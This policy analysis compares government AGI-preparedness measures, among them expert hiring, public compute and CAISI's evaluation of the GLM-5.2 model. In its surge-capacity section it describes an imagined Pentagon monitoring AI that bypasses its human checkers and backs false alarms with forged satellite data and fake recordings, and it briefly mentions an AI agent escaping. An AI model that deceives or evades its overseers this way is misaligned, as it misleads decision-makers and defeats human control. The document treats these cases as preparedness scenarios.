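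IFP's list includes tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, as well as security guidelines for model weights. So IFP and Marsh, who both looked carefully for safe early measures, reached different verdicts on some of the same policies. They disagree largely about the value of an American lead. IFP wants to extend it to give the United States more time and leverage. Marsh agrees that a lead could allow more time for safety work, and that a threatened China might become keener to negotiate. But if China already wants a deal and the United States is reluctant, a bigger lead could make the Americans less willing to accept one. Marsh calls this uncertainty about whether a lead would help or hurt "sign-uncertainty". The "US-China race" column is therefore too broad for judging export controls, because their effect may depend on how much each government wants an agreement.

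Marsh's plans also show a problem with regret tables, which normally assume that the government's actions don't affect which future occurs. Plans A to D are partly government choices, and Marsh values the chip register largely because it makes Plan A more likely. An analyst who scored the register separately under each plan would miss that benefit. RAND's scenarios also depend partly on government choices, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that American export controls could affect how centralised AGI development becomes. An analyst can avoid the problem by defining futures by things the government cannot influence, such as how difficult alignment turns out to be.

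The AI Futures Project later wrote Plan A out in full in *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the means as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. This detail helps readers check whether a plan makes sense from start to finish, but its robustness depends on what the same policies would do if, for example, China refused to take part.

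### Keeping options open

In RAND's Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and to leave decision-makers with as many long-term options as possible. They do not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to restrict the pace of progress. The strategy requires a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled military capabilities.

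The strategy's regret would probably be largest in a future where the first country to reach AGI gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that had concentrated on surviving the transition might then find that its rival had taken away most of its options. If no such advantage exists, the strategy avoids much unnecessary danger.

Options can also expire while a government waits. Marsh argues that an agreement with China will become harder to verify as the world accumulates more chips and China builds up its own supply chain. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* similarly argues that Europe should start on a high-security data centre now because physical infrastructure takes years to build. But keeping this option open is expensive, and money spent on a data centre can't be spent on anything else.

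Planning requires much less commitment. IFP wants CAISI to draw up guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress, including risk thresholds and plans for moving researchers and compute to safer work. It does not ask anyone to commit to carrying out the guidelines, and sees most of their value in the planning itself.

### What calculated regret looks like

RAND has applied robust decision making to AI policy, but to a question about the economy. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures. The futures varied in factors such as how fast automation spread and how much it raised productivity. Sytsma scored each package on growth, inequality, regret and the chance of reaching a desired outcome. Whichever objective Sytsma used, every top-performing package included strong incentives to improve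 processes that firms had already automated. A claim of robustness needs this kind of evidence, though it covers only the futures that the model can produce.

An estimate of regret can depend heavily on which futures the model includes. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compares a world that restricts AI to assisting people with one that allows autonomous agents. The agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, which gives some idea of the regret from forgoing them if all goes well. But the calculation assumes that developers have solved alignment, so it leaves out the future in which allowing agents might cause the greatest regret.

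*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a calculation closer to the six measures, about how much of an AI company's compute should go to safety research. In Gan's model, a regulator must set the share before knowing how safety research works. The model includes 13 possibilities, which differ in, among other things, how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also speeds up dangerous capabilities. The regulator applies the minimax-regret rule, measuring regret as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with an informed choice.

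In the ten cases where safety research does not advance capabilities, the chosen rule is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best rule on the same list. In the other three, the gap reaches 5.9 points at Gan's main budget if customers can use all the compute that becomes free once capability research ends. Finding out in advance whether safety research advances capabilities would reduce that gap to zero, while finding out whether the research is weak would not reduce it at all, so a regulator who can investigate only one question should choose the first.

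Regret compares a choice only with the other choices available, so a recommendation can have close to zero regret and still be unsafe if all the choices are terrible. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, as a premise of the scenario and not an estimate. With the safety technology known, the best constant rule at the same budget still leaves a chance of about 58 percent.

No known study scores the six measures across futures in this way. Such a study would need to estimate, for instance, how much fifty more government evaluators would lower the chance of disaster in a stall, a race and a loss of control. At present, any figure would be largely guesswork. It would be much easier to mark whether each measure helps or harms in each future, and that would be enough to test whether the measure is always better than doing nothing.

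## Does hiring technical experts into government help in every scenario?

A government that understands AI should make fewer mistakes whether progress stalls, rivals race or people lose control of a system. That makes hiring technical experts the easiest of the six measures to defend. But how much it helps depends on which experts the government brings in, who pays them and whom they work for.

Many of the proposals would have the government borrow technical experts temporarily. Employing hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries would probably cost more than federal budgets allow, and their knowledge would quickly become outdated once they left the companies that build the newest models.

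### Routes into government

Filling an ordinary federal job usually means advertising it and ranking the applicants. Special hiring authorities let an agency skip some of these steps. The main routes for bringing in an AI specialist quickly are:

| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, but not companies | The agency, the home institution or both | Two years, extendable to four |
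| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or the home employer if the expert waives federal pay | No doing regular employees' work or covering staff shortages |
| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | The agency | 30 days, extendable once to 60 |
| Schedule A, academic | University and college faculty | The agency | 130 working days a year |
| Schedule A, fellowships and exchanges | Depends on the programme; can include company staff | The agency | Four years |

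In an IPA assignment, an employer lends an expert to an agency, and the expert keeps their old job. If the employer keeps paying the salary, the expert can cost the government almost nothing. The process usually takes three to six months, partly because the employer and the agency have to negotiate an agreement. Schedule A is more flexible because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, can add new categories to it without asking Congress.

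Hiring company researchers can also create conflicts of interest, since many of them own shares or stock options in their employer. An agency can designate short-term recruits as "special government employees", who work no more than 130 days a year, may keep their outside salary and face lighter conflict-of-interest rules. Criminal law still bars them from taking a substantial part in any matter that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's, unless they get a waiver. The Pentagon can also bring in company employees for short stints through an exchange programme that Congress approved in the defence law for 2017.

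A reserve corps would combine several of these routes. The government would recruit experts, give them security clearances and training, then leave them in their normal jobs until a crisis. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a civilian digital reserve in 2021, and Rosen and Covino want such a corps now. Marsh suggests building one on the National Defense Executive Reserve, a provision of the Defense Production Act.

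### What a crisis would require

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in late 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI, compares these routes with the needs of seven imagined crises. In one, hackers steal the weights of a model that can help design pathogens and post them online. In another, a Pentagon system for monitoring threats bypasses its human checkers and raises alert levels based on false evidence.

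The report divides the necessary expertise into eight kinds and lists which of them each crisis calls for. Adding up those lists gives the last column here:

| Kind of expertise | Typical work | Crises that need it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Stress-testing models and finding out what went wrong | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Developing ways to understand and control AI | 6 |
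| Multi-agent safety | Studying what happens when models interact | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watching compute use; rolling back or shutting down systems | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Securing weights; removing hidden backdoors | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing contaminated or sensitive data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking security controls against standards | 1 |
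| Application security and abuse prevention | Blocking malicious prompts and misuse | 0 |

By this count, evaluators are the most versatile recruits, which fits the prominence of evaluation in the reports compared earlier. But the count doesn't show that AI specialists would be useful in most emergencies, because the team deliberately chose crises in which such specialists could make a substantial difference. It also left out futures such as a stall, in which there may be no emergency.

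The Institute concluded that the existing hiring routes are too slow. A crisis might require outside experts within days or weeks, but even the faster hiring authorities routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months more. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or longer. People who are not US citizens cannot get a clearance, and they earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Agencies also disagree about how much past drug use to forgive, and many hiring managers don't know enough about AI to judge the candidates.

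The six recommendations are to:

1. make an inventory of the AI security experts each agency already has;
2. set up a national AI reserve corps;
3. write crisis work into government contracts and keep some contractors on call;
4. create a new hiring authority for AI security experts, or open the IPA to companies;
5. speed up security clearances and make the standards more consistent;
6. train and recruit people who know how to hire AI specialists.

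The Institute thinks only the reserve corps might be enough by itself. Its main advantage is that the delays in bringing members in would come before the crisis. Its main weakness is that members' employers might need them at the same time as the government. A company whose model was spreading across the internet would be reluctant to lend out its best security staff, and under the IPA either side can end an assignment at any time. Some researchers at leading AI companies also told the Institute's team that they would be less likely to join a corps run by the Department of Homeland Security.

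A reserve or a set of contracts also can't replace permanent staff. Federal rules require agencies to have employees who can evaluate a contractor's work and propose alternatives, so that the contractor doesn't make the government's decisions. An agency with no employees who understand AI might not know which outside experts to believe, however many it consulted.

### Hiring, losses and more hiring

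President Biden's executive order on AI launched a "National AI Talent Surge" in October 2023. According to the Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), agencies had hired more than 150 people by the end of March 2024. They planned to hire over 500 more by the end of fiscal year 2025 and said they needed at least 350 beyond that. The Office of Personnel Management let agencies hire for AI jobs without rating and ranking candidates, and about 30 percent of AI job announcements used this permission. Two fellowship programmes received over 2,500 applications in the two weeks after the order.

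These figures are weak evidence of readiness for AGI. The total covers "AI-enabling" roles, such as lawyers, recruiters and programme managers, and many recruits were hired to help agencies use AI in public services. Some also lacked the means to do technical work. In a survey of 161 federal employees, about half had no access to the data, software or computing resources needed to build, test or audit AI.

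Many technical staff left the federal government in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security had hired about 50 people for its AI Corps the year before, and some of them resigned or took the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation. Senior leaders left the Pentagon's main AI office. A government-wide hiring freeze, which exempted national security and public safety roles, made it harder to replace people. The total loss of AI expertise is hard to establish because the government has no complete list of the experts it employs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was still rebuilding in September 2026, when about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

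By then the administration was recruiting again through Tech Force, which it had launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. The goal was 1,000 people in the first group. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports a slow start, with ten recruits having begun work by May, about 60 by June and about 500 by mid-November. Officials in other agencies blamed lengthy onboarding and the legal preference for veterans. Kupor, who directs OPM, said the programme was going well, and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

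The Pentagon opened a branch called War Force on 30 June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). It is meant to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). Some of the earlier effort also survived. The US Digital Corps, a fellowship that expanded during the 2023 surge, graduated its largest class in July 2026. Kupor told the fellows that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so the class probably included people from the surge.

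CAISI has had much less success. In late 2025 it had slightly more than 20 staff, about a fifth of what CNAS estimated it needed. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and other staff had left too. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, so it can afford a much larger team.

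The United States has recently been better at recruiting young engineers than at keeping the evaluators it would need in all seven of the Institute's crises. Several hundred engineers could greatly improve ordinary government software without making up for a shortage at CAISI.

### The pay gap

The Executive Office of the President acknowledged in 2024 that government cannot match private pay for technical roles. Top researchers at leading AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, sometimes more than ten million. A researcher earning $1 million would take a pay cut of about five-sixths to become a federal consultant at the 2025 pay limit. The gap is smaller for people at universities and young companies, though Marsh considers federal salaries low even by the standards of AI non-profits.

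More money would not solve everything. Marsh thinks putting scarce experts in narrow jobs under managers who know little about AI would be foolish and would put off good applicants. He would rather place them in small teams that work across departments, mainly in the White House and the Department of Commerce. He also warns against hiring only people who share the administration's politics or its exact views on AI, because they would be less likely to point out leaders' mistakes.

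Employers could close the gap by continuing to pay the people they lend, but this gives them more influence over what those people do.

### When more expertise could do harm

Suppose the government had to check a company's claim to have reached AGI, as in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. A researcher on loan from that company would have an incentive to support the claim, and one from a competitor would have an incentive to dispute it. The law on financial interests might bar both from the assessment, even if they were the most knowledgeable people available.

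The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would still make it easier for companies to lend staff to the government. It argues that crisis assignments are short and mostly technical, which leaves little room to influence policy, and that Congress could add time limits, disclosure requirements and a ban on writing regulations. These safeguards would help, but technical work isn't always neutral. For example, a finding that a particular model caused an accident could cost its developer a lot of money.

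Government hiring can also weaken outside research. Non-profits that study AI safety or test models are small, so losing two or three people could end a project. The IPA covers universities and non-profits but excludes companies, so an agency that relied on it would take independent researchers who check the companies' claims, but none of the companies' own staff. Short assignments do less damage because the researchers return with a better understanding of government.

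Marsh considers a more serious danger, that technical staff could help the executive branch take control of the AI industry and concentrate power. He judges this a minor drawback because the United States is still fairly resistant to coups and because much of the risk of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret. The second reason is partly persuasive, since officials who understand AI are more likely to notice what a company is hiding. But if those officials can report only to the president, they do little to stop the president from concentrating power.

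Recent changes at CAISI make this a practical worry. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. ABC News cited two former officials who said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money, and both could happen. CAISI had already stopped publishing its research by August, when Congress began asking why.

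Spreading expertise across more than one branch of government would reduce the danger. Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress that would have its own AGI staff and could compel company leaders to testify. With such arrangements, hiring experts would probably help in every future the reports describe, though it might not always be the best use of the money. If AI progress stalled, agencies would still need people who could buy and use the technology sensibly, but a large staff of frontier specialists would have little to do.

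### Which skills will still be scarce?

AI systems now do much of the programming and analysis that governments have been trying to hire people to do, so a small team of evaluators can run more tests than it could a few years ago. The team still has to decide which tests matter and recognise misleading results, and somebody has to take responsibility for telling a minister or president that a system is unsafe.

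Checking the work is hardest when the system under investigation may be deceptive. In the Institute's Pentagon crisis scenario, the threat-monitoring system supports its false alarms with forged satellite data and fake recordings of enemy leaders. Investigators who used a similar model to examine that evidence would need an independent way to confirm the model's conclusions. The model would also probably come from one of the companies they were supposed to oversee.

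People who know both AI and a second field well, such as biology or cybersecurity, may also stay scarce. Officials and experts interviewed for the surge-capacity report described such people as exceedingly rare. People with both kinds of knowledge can help specialists understand each other, which matters because a crisis is usually over before the specialists learn to do so on their own. AI may make some of this explaining easier, but it won't give an official the experience to know when a biologist and a software engineer are using the same word for different things.

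In August 2026 OPM set a goal that at least a third of external federal hires should be early in their careers, as Newhouse reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). This goal makes sense if AI progress is slow and agencies have years to train people. If progress is fast, AI may take over much of a junior engineer's work within a two-year term, and a government would get more from a few experienced people who already have clearances and the authority to act.

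## What would governments do with their own computing power?

Technical staff need computing power, but how much depends on the job, so two reports that recommend public compute can be proposing very different things. CNAS's estimate for a well-staffed CAISI includes $5 million a year for compute, about 8 percent of the total. SCSP wanted a government cluster that could reach AGI, which would probably cost thousands of times as much.

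### Four uses for public compute

The cheapest use is running evaluations. Testers run a model on many tasks, often several times each. If the developer hosts the model, most of the computation runs on the developer's chips. Testers need their own chips for models whose weights are public, and for tests that the developer shouldn't see. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, $5 million would keep about 190 chips running all year.

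Academic and safety researchers need more computing power. They train small models, modify open ones and study their inner workings, so a national programme needs thousands of chips to share among hundreds of teams. Some research needs special equipment instead. IFP wants testbeds where engineers can build and try to defeat devices that verify how a rival is using its chips. It estimates that a single advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions.

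A third use is running models on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet, so the chips have to be inside the network. Mitre told senators that defence staff needed "sufficient compute" and the right networks to experiment with AI. The amount of computing power needed depends on how many people use the models. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has run OpenAI models on Venado, a machine with 2,560 Nvidia AI chips, which the lab moved to a classified network in 2025.

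Training a government model can require far more computing power than any of these. A specialised scientific model may need only a few hundred chips, but a general model near the frontier needs tens or hundreds of thousands.

| Use | Example | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | CNAS's compute budget for CAISI | 190 | 0.3 MW | $5 million a year |
| Academic and safety research | Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 5 MW | £225 million |
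| Classified networks | Ten racks | 720 | 1.3 MW | $30 million for the racks |
| Training a large model | Solstice, United States | 100,000 | 200 MW | $4 billion for the racks |

Most of these figures are rough estimates. Those for Solstice, the largest machine the US Department of Energy has planned, assume Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A Blackwell rack holds 72 chips and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so Solstice would need about 1,400 racks. At IFP's price, the racks would cost about $4.2 billion, excluding the building and the network. They would draw about 180 megawatts, or a little over 200 with cooling. That is about a sixth of the 1,200 megawatts or so planned for OpenAI's data centre site in Abilene, Texas.

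Solstice could still train a capable model. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran at 35 percent of that speed for 90 days, the total would be

100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about thirty times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But AI companies have advanced a lot since then, and many groups of scientists will have to share Solstice.

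### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computing, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, and it relies heavily on resources that companies and federal agencies contribute. According to Government Executive (2026), the partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the pilot was due to expire in January 2026.

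NSF has instead made NAIRR a lasting programme. In September 2026 it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will run a single portal, train users and connect them with computers. It will not buy physical infrastructure, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for applicants. In 2023 the task force that designed NAIRR asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

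The number of NAIRR users has grown. GovCIO's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reported an earlier count of more than 500 projects and 5,000 students. By September, Bruch put the total at about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. These counts don't show how much computing each team got or how many teams work on safety, though interpretability, security and trust are among NAIRR's official aims.

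Donated computing also has a drawback for safety research, because a team that wants to show that a company's model is dangerous may depend on that company, or on one of its investors, for chips.

Congress has been slower than NSF. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved one version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024) and another in June 2026, by 29 votes to 0 (House Science Committee). Each version still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Without a law, a later NSF director could close the programme much more easily.

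NSF is also expanding computing outside NAIRR. In August it announced a $100 million programme of shared regional centres (*New NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs*).

### Energy Department computers and the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy runs the government's largest computers, partly because it looks after the nuclear stockpile. In October 2025 it announced two AI machines to be built with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The plans were for Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025) reported that scientists would use them to train new frontier models, among other things. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reported that the department already planned a new supercomputer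 and an AI cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but the Department of Energy gave no price or delivery date for Solstice, according to *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025). The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's undated page *Genesis Mission* describes both as "still in early stages of development". According to gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, the plan for Solstice had changed by May 2026 to Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which would mean the original chips were out of date before they were installed.

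Lux, the AI cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has also been delayed. The laboratory first planned to deploy it in early 2026. In May the laboratory expected it to be running by July, and in July AMD, which makes its chips, expected funded projects to start in October.

These machines are part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by connecting federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal authority. IFP counted $320 million in awards for the shared platform and another $294 million on offer for research teams, most of it from the department's regular budget.

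In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies (White House, 2026, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*). That week the president's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), so at least some of the money may come from other research. The administration has also asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Energy Department office that would help build more AI supercomputers. When IFP reviewed the request, the House had signalled that it would not provide the extra money and the Senate had not decided.

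The American Institute of Physics reported that the first 278 projects involve 342 institutions, including 142 universities and 157 companies. GovCIO reported that all 342 would get access to the American Science Cloud, the platform that links the laboratories' computers and data.

Very little of this was for the purposes the AGI reports proposed. The White House's list of challenges includes cancer, the power grid, quantum computing and nuclear weapons components. It also includes early detection of biological threats, which the players in RAND's Viral Uplift exercises wanted. According to Skinner, the Defense Department is paying $30 million in 2026, and a projected $150 million in 2027, for a biosecurity computing project with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. But none of the challenges involves testing or aligning frontier models. A president could move federal chips to that work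 in an emergency, though the move would go much faster if CAISI and the laboratories had agreed beforehand on who gets which machines.

The Energy Department also offers land for private AI data centres. In July 2025 it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Leasing this land gives the government no computing power unless the lease includes some. Earlier that year IFP had proposed "Special Compute Zones", where companies that accepted strict security requirements could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts.

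### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's programme has a similar name, but there the government pays for the machines and researchers apply for time on them. The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. A smaller one, Dawn, is in Cambridge. In its Compute Roadmap, also from July 2025, the government promised to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030.

The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to these machines, so its testers don't have to ask a company for chips. CAISI has no comparable national machine to itself. But 5,448 chips is only about half as many as Equinox has, and far too few to compete with the leading companies at training general models.

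British plans have also been unstable. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing projects, £500 million for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Isambard-AI, which was already under construction, went ahead. Ten months later the government revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million.

### Which uses help in every future?

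The table below gives a judgement of how each use compares with not having the compute, in each of the four futures from the earlier regret example.

| Use | Stall | Steady progress | US-China race | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Academic and safety research | Helps | Helps | Probably helps | Helps if early enough |
| Classified networks | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Could harm |
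| Training a large model | Mostly wasted | Soon outdated | Could help or harm | Probably harms |

Of the four recommendations, only evaluation compute is clearly better than nothing in every column. If progress stalled, agencies would still need to check the models they bought, and they could lend spare chips to scientists. If an AI agent escaped, investigators would need an isolated system to analyze a copy of it. Evaluation compute also costs little enough that buying it by mistake wouldn't matter much. But the chips are useless unless agencies also have people to run the tests.

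Research compute is nearly as safe. The main doubt is that some safety research may also make AI more capable, as in Gan's model. With a few dozen chips, university teams are unlikely to advance frontier AI much, but they may also be unable to study problems that appear only in the largest models.

A reliable model on a classified network could help analysts in most futures. An unreliable one would be close to secrets and military systems, and its developer would find it harder to notice problems because outsiders can't routinely monitor the network.

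A large training cluster is much riskier. If AI progress stalled, physicists and biologists could use some of it, but the government would have paid billions for chips that lose value quickly. In a race, the government would compete with American companies for the same chips, electricity and engineers, so the cluster might give it more control without speeding up the country's AI development. Chinese analysts could see the building in satellite images but not what was being trained inside, and might assume the worst, which is the instability Mitre and Predd warned about. If alignment turned out to be hard, the government would be another developer that could lose control of a model.

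A government computing cluster could also concentrate power. A president with a frontier model and the chips to run it would depend less on companies, whose staff can speak out or refuse to help. SCSP's supporters might answer that power can concentrate in companies too. IFP takes this risk seriously, since a company that automated its own research might keep for itself models far better than any the public could use. A government cluster might counterbalance such a company, but only if someone other than the president could see how the cluster was being used.

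### Buying or renting

Renting has become more attractive because AI gets cheaper so quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. A government that bought enough chips to run today's models for everyone in its civil service would soon have too many.

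However, the estimate exaggerates how fast the chips themselves lose value, because much of the fall comes from better models and software, which also run on older chips. Evaluators also always want to test the newest models, which may cost as much to run as last year's newest models did.

The choice between buying and renting depends more on how busy the chips are. At IFP's rack price, a chip costs about $42,000. Renting one continuously at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year, so buying pays off after about 19 months, not counting electricity, staff and a building. If the chip is busy only a third of the time and the government could rent by the hour instead, buying takes nearly five years to pay off, and by then the chip would be several generations old. A research service with a long queue should lean towards buying, while an evaluation team that is busy mainly around new releases should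 rent most of what it needs.

The Energy Department is already mixing the two. GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) reported that Oak Ridge is leasing Lux but operates it and provides the space, power and cooling. The Argonne deal includes immediate access to Oracle's existing computers. According to GovCIO, Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said the government will leave designing and building the largest new computers to others. IFP similarly suggests that the department may be better placed to coordinate others and reduce their risks than to lead, because industry spends so much more on compute.

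Classified work and tests on stolen or hostile models require chips that the government physically controls, even if it leases them. IFP wanted the Defense Department to build and operate a pilot cluster for such work, with security strong enough to withstand routine attacks by the most capable states.

Commercial clouds could handle most of the rest, under a contract that guarantees a certain number of chips at short notice. Under an ordinary contract, the government might not get enough chips in a crisis, because demand from everyone else would rise at the same time. Some cloud companies also build frontier models or own shares in the companies that do. The government could end up renting chips from Microsoft, Google or Amazon to investigate a model in which that company had invested billions.

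## Can governments test frontier models well enough for it to matter?

Government testers can measure some dangerous abilities fairly well, especially breaking into computer systems. They find it much harder to learn how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. Even an accurate result is useful only if somebody would act differently because of it.

### How an evaluation runs

A full evaluation has six steps:

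1. The testers write a threat model, which describes who might do harm with the AI model, or how it might do harm by itself.
2. They choose tasks that someone would have to complete to cause that harm.
3. They try to draw out everything the model can do, which testers call elicitation.
4. They compare its scores with those of human experts.
5. They report the results.
6. Somebody decides what to do.

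CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the middle steps. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and let anyone download its weights. CAISI's report is dated 8 July.

CAISI's choice of tests implies three threats: people using the model for hacking or dangerous biology, and outsiders hijacking it while it works for someone else. The main hacking test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

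Testers spend much of their effort on elicitation, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. CAISI tested American models with the developers' external filters switched off. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10 percent lower on the mathematics tests without a particular prompt from Z.ai.

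These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
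| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models score almost the same in the last two rows but differ clearly on PortBench. CAISI has kept PortBench's questions private, so developers can't have trained on them. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

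To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91 percent of the time.

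On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was about level with Opus 4.6, which was released only four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI had put an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI also tested the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

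### What the example leaves out

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 only with other models. An official who learns that the model hacks about as well as Opus 4.6 still needs to know what a criminal could do with Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute sorts hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute described the first model it had tested that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years' experience.

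Biology is harder to judge this way. IFP cites research in which models significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Good answers to such questions would give an attacker some help, but the results don't show that a beginner using the model could grow a virus.

CAISI's report also didn't state a decision. People had been able to download the weights for three weeks by the time it appeared, so nobody could have stopped the release. The report could still help officials decide how urgently to fix software flaws and whether to let agencies use the model, and help them estimate how much of a lead American companies have.

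### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI has never had much money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. A federal modernisation fund promised another $10 million in July 2024, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years. By November 2025, according to CNAS, CAISI had received almost 60 percent of that money and had already repaid 20 percent.

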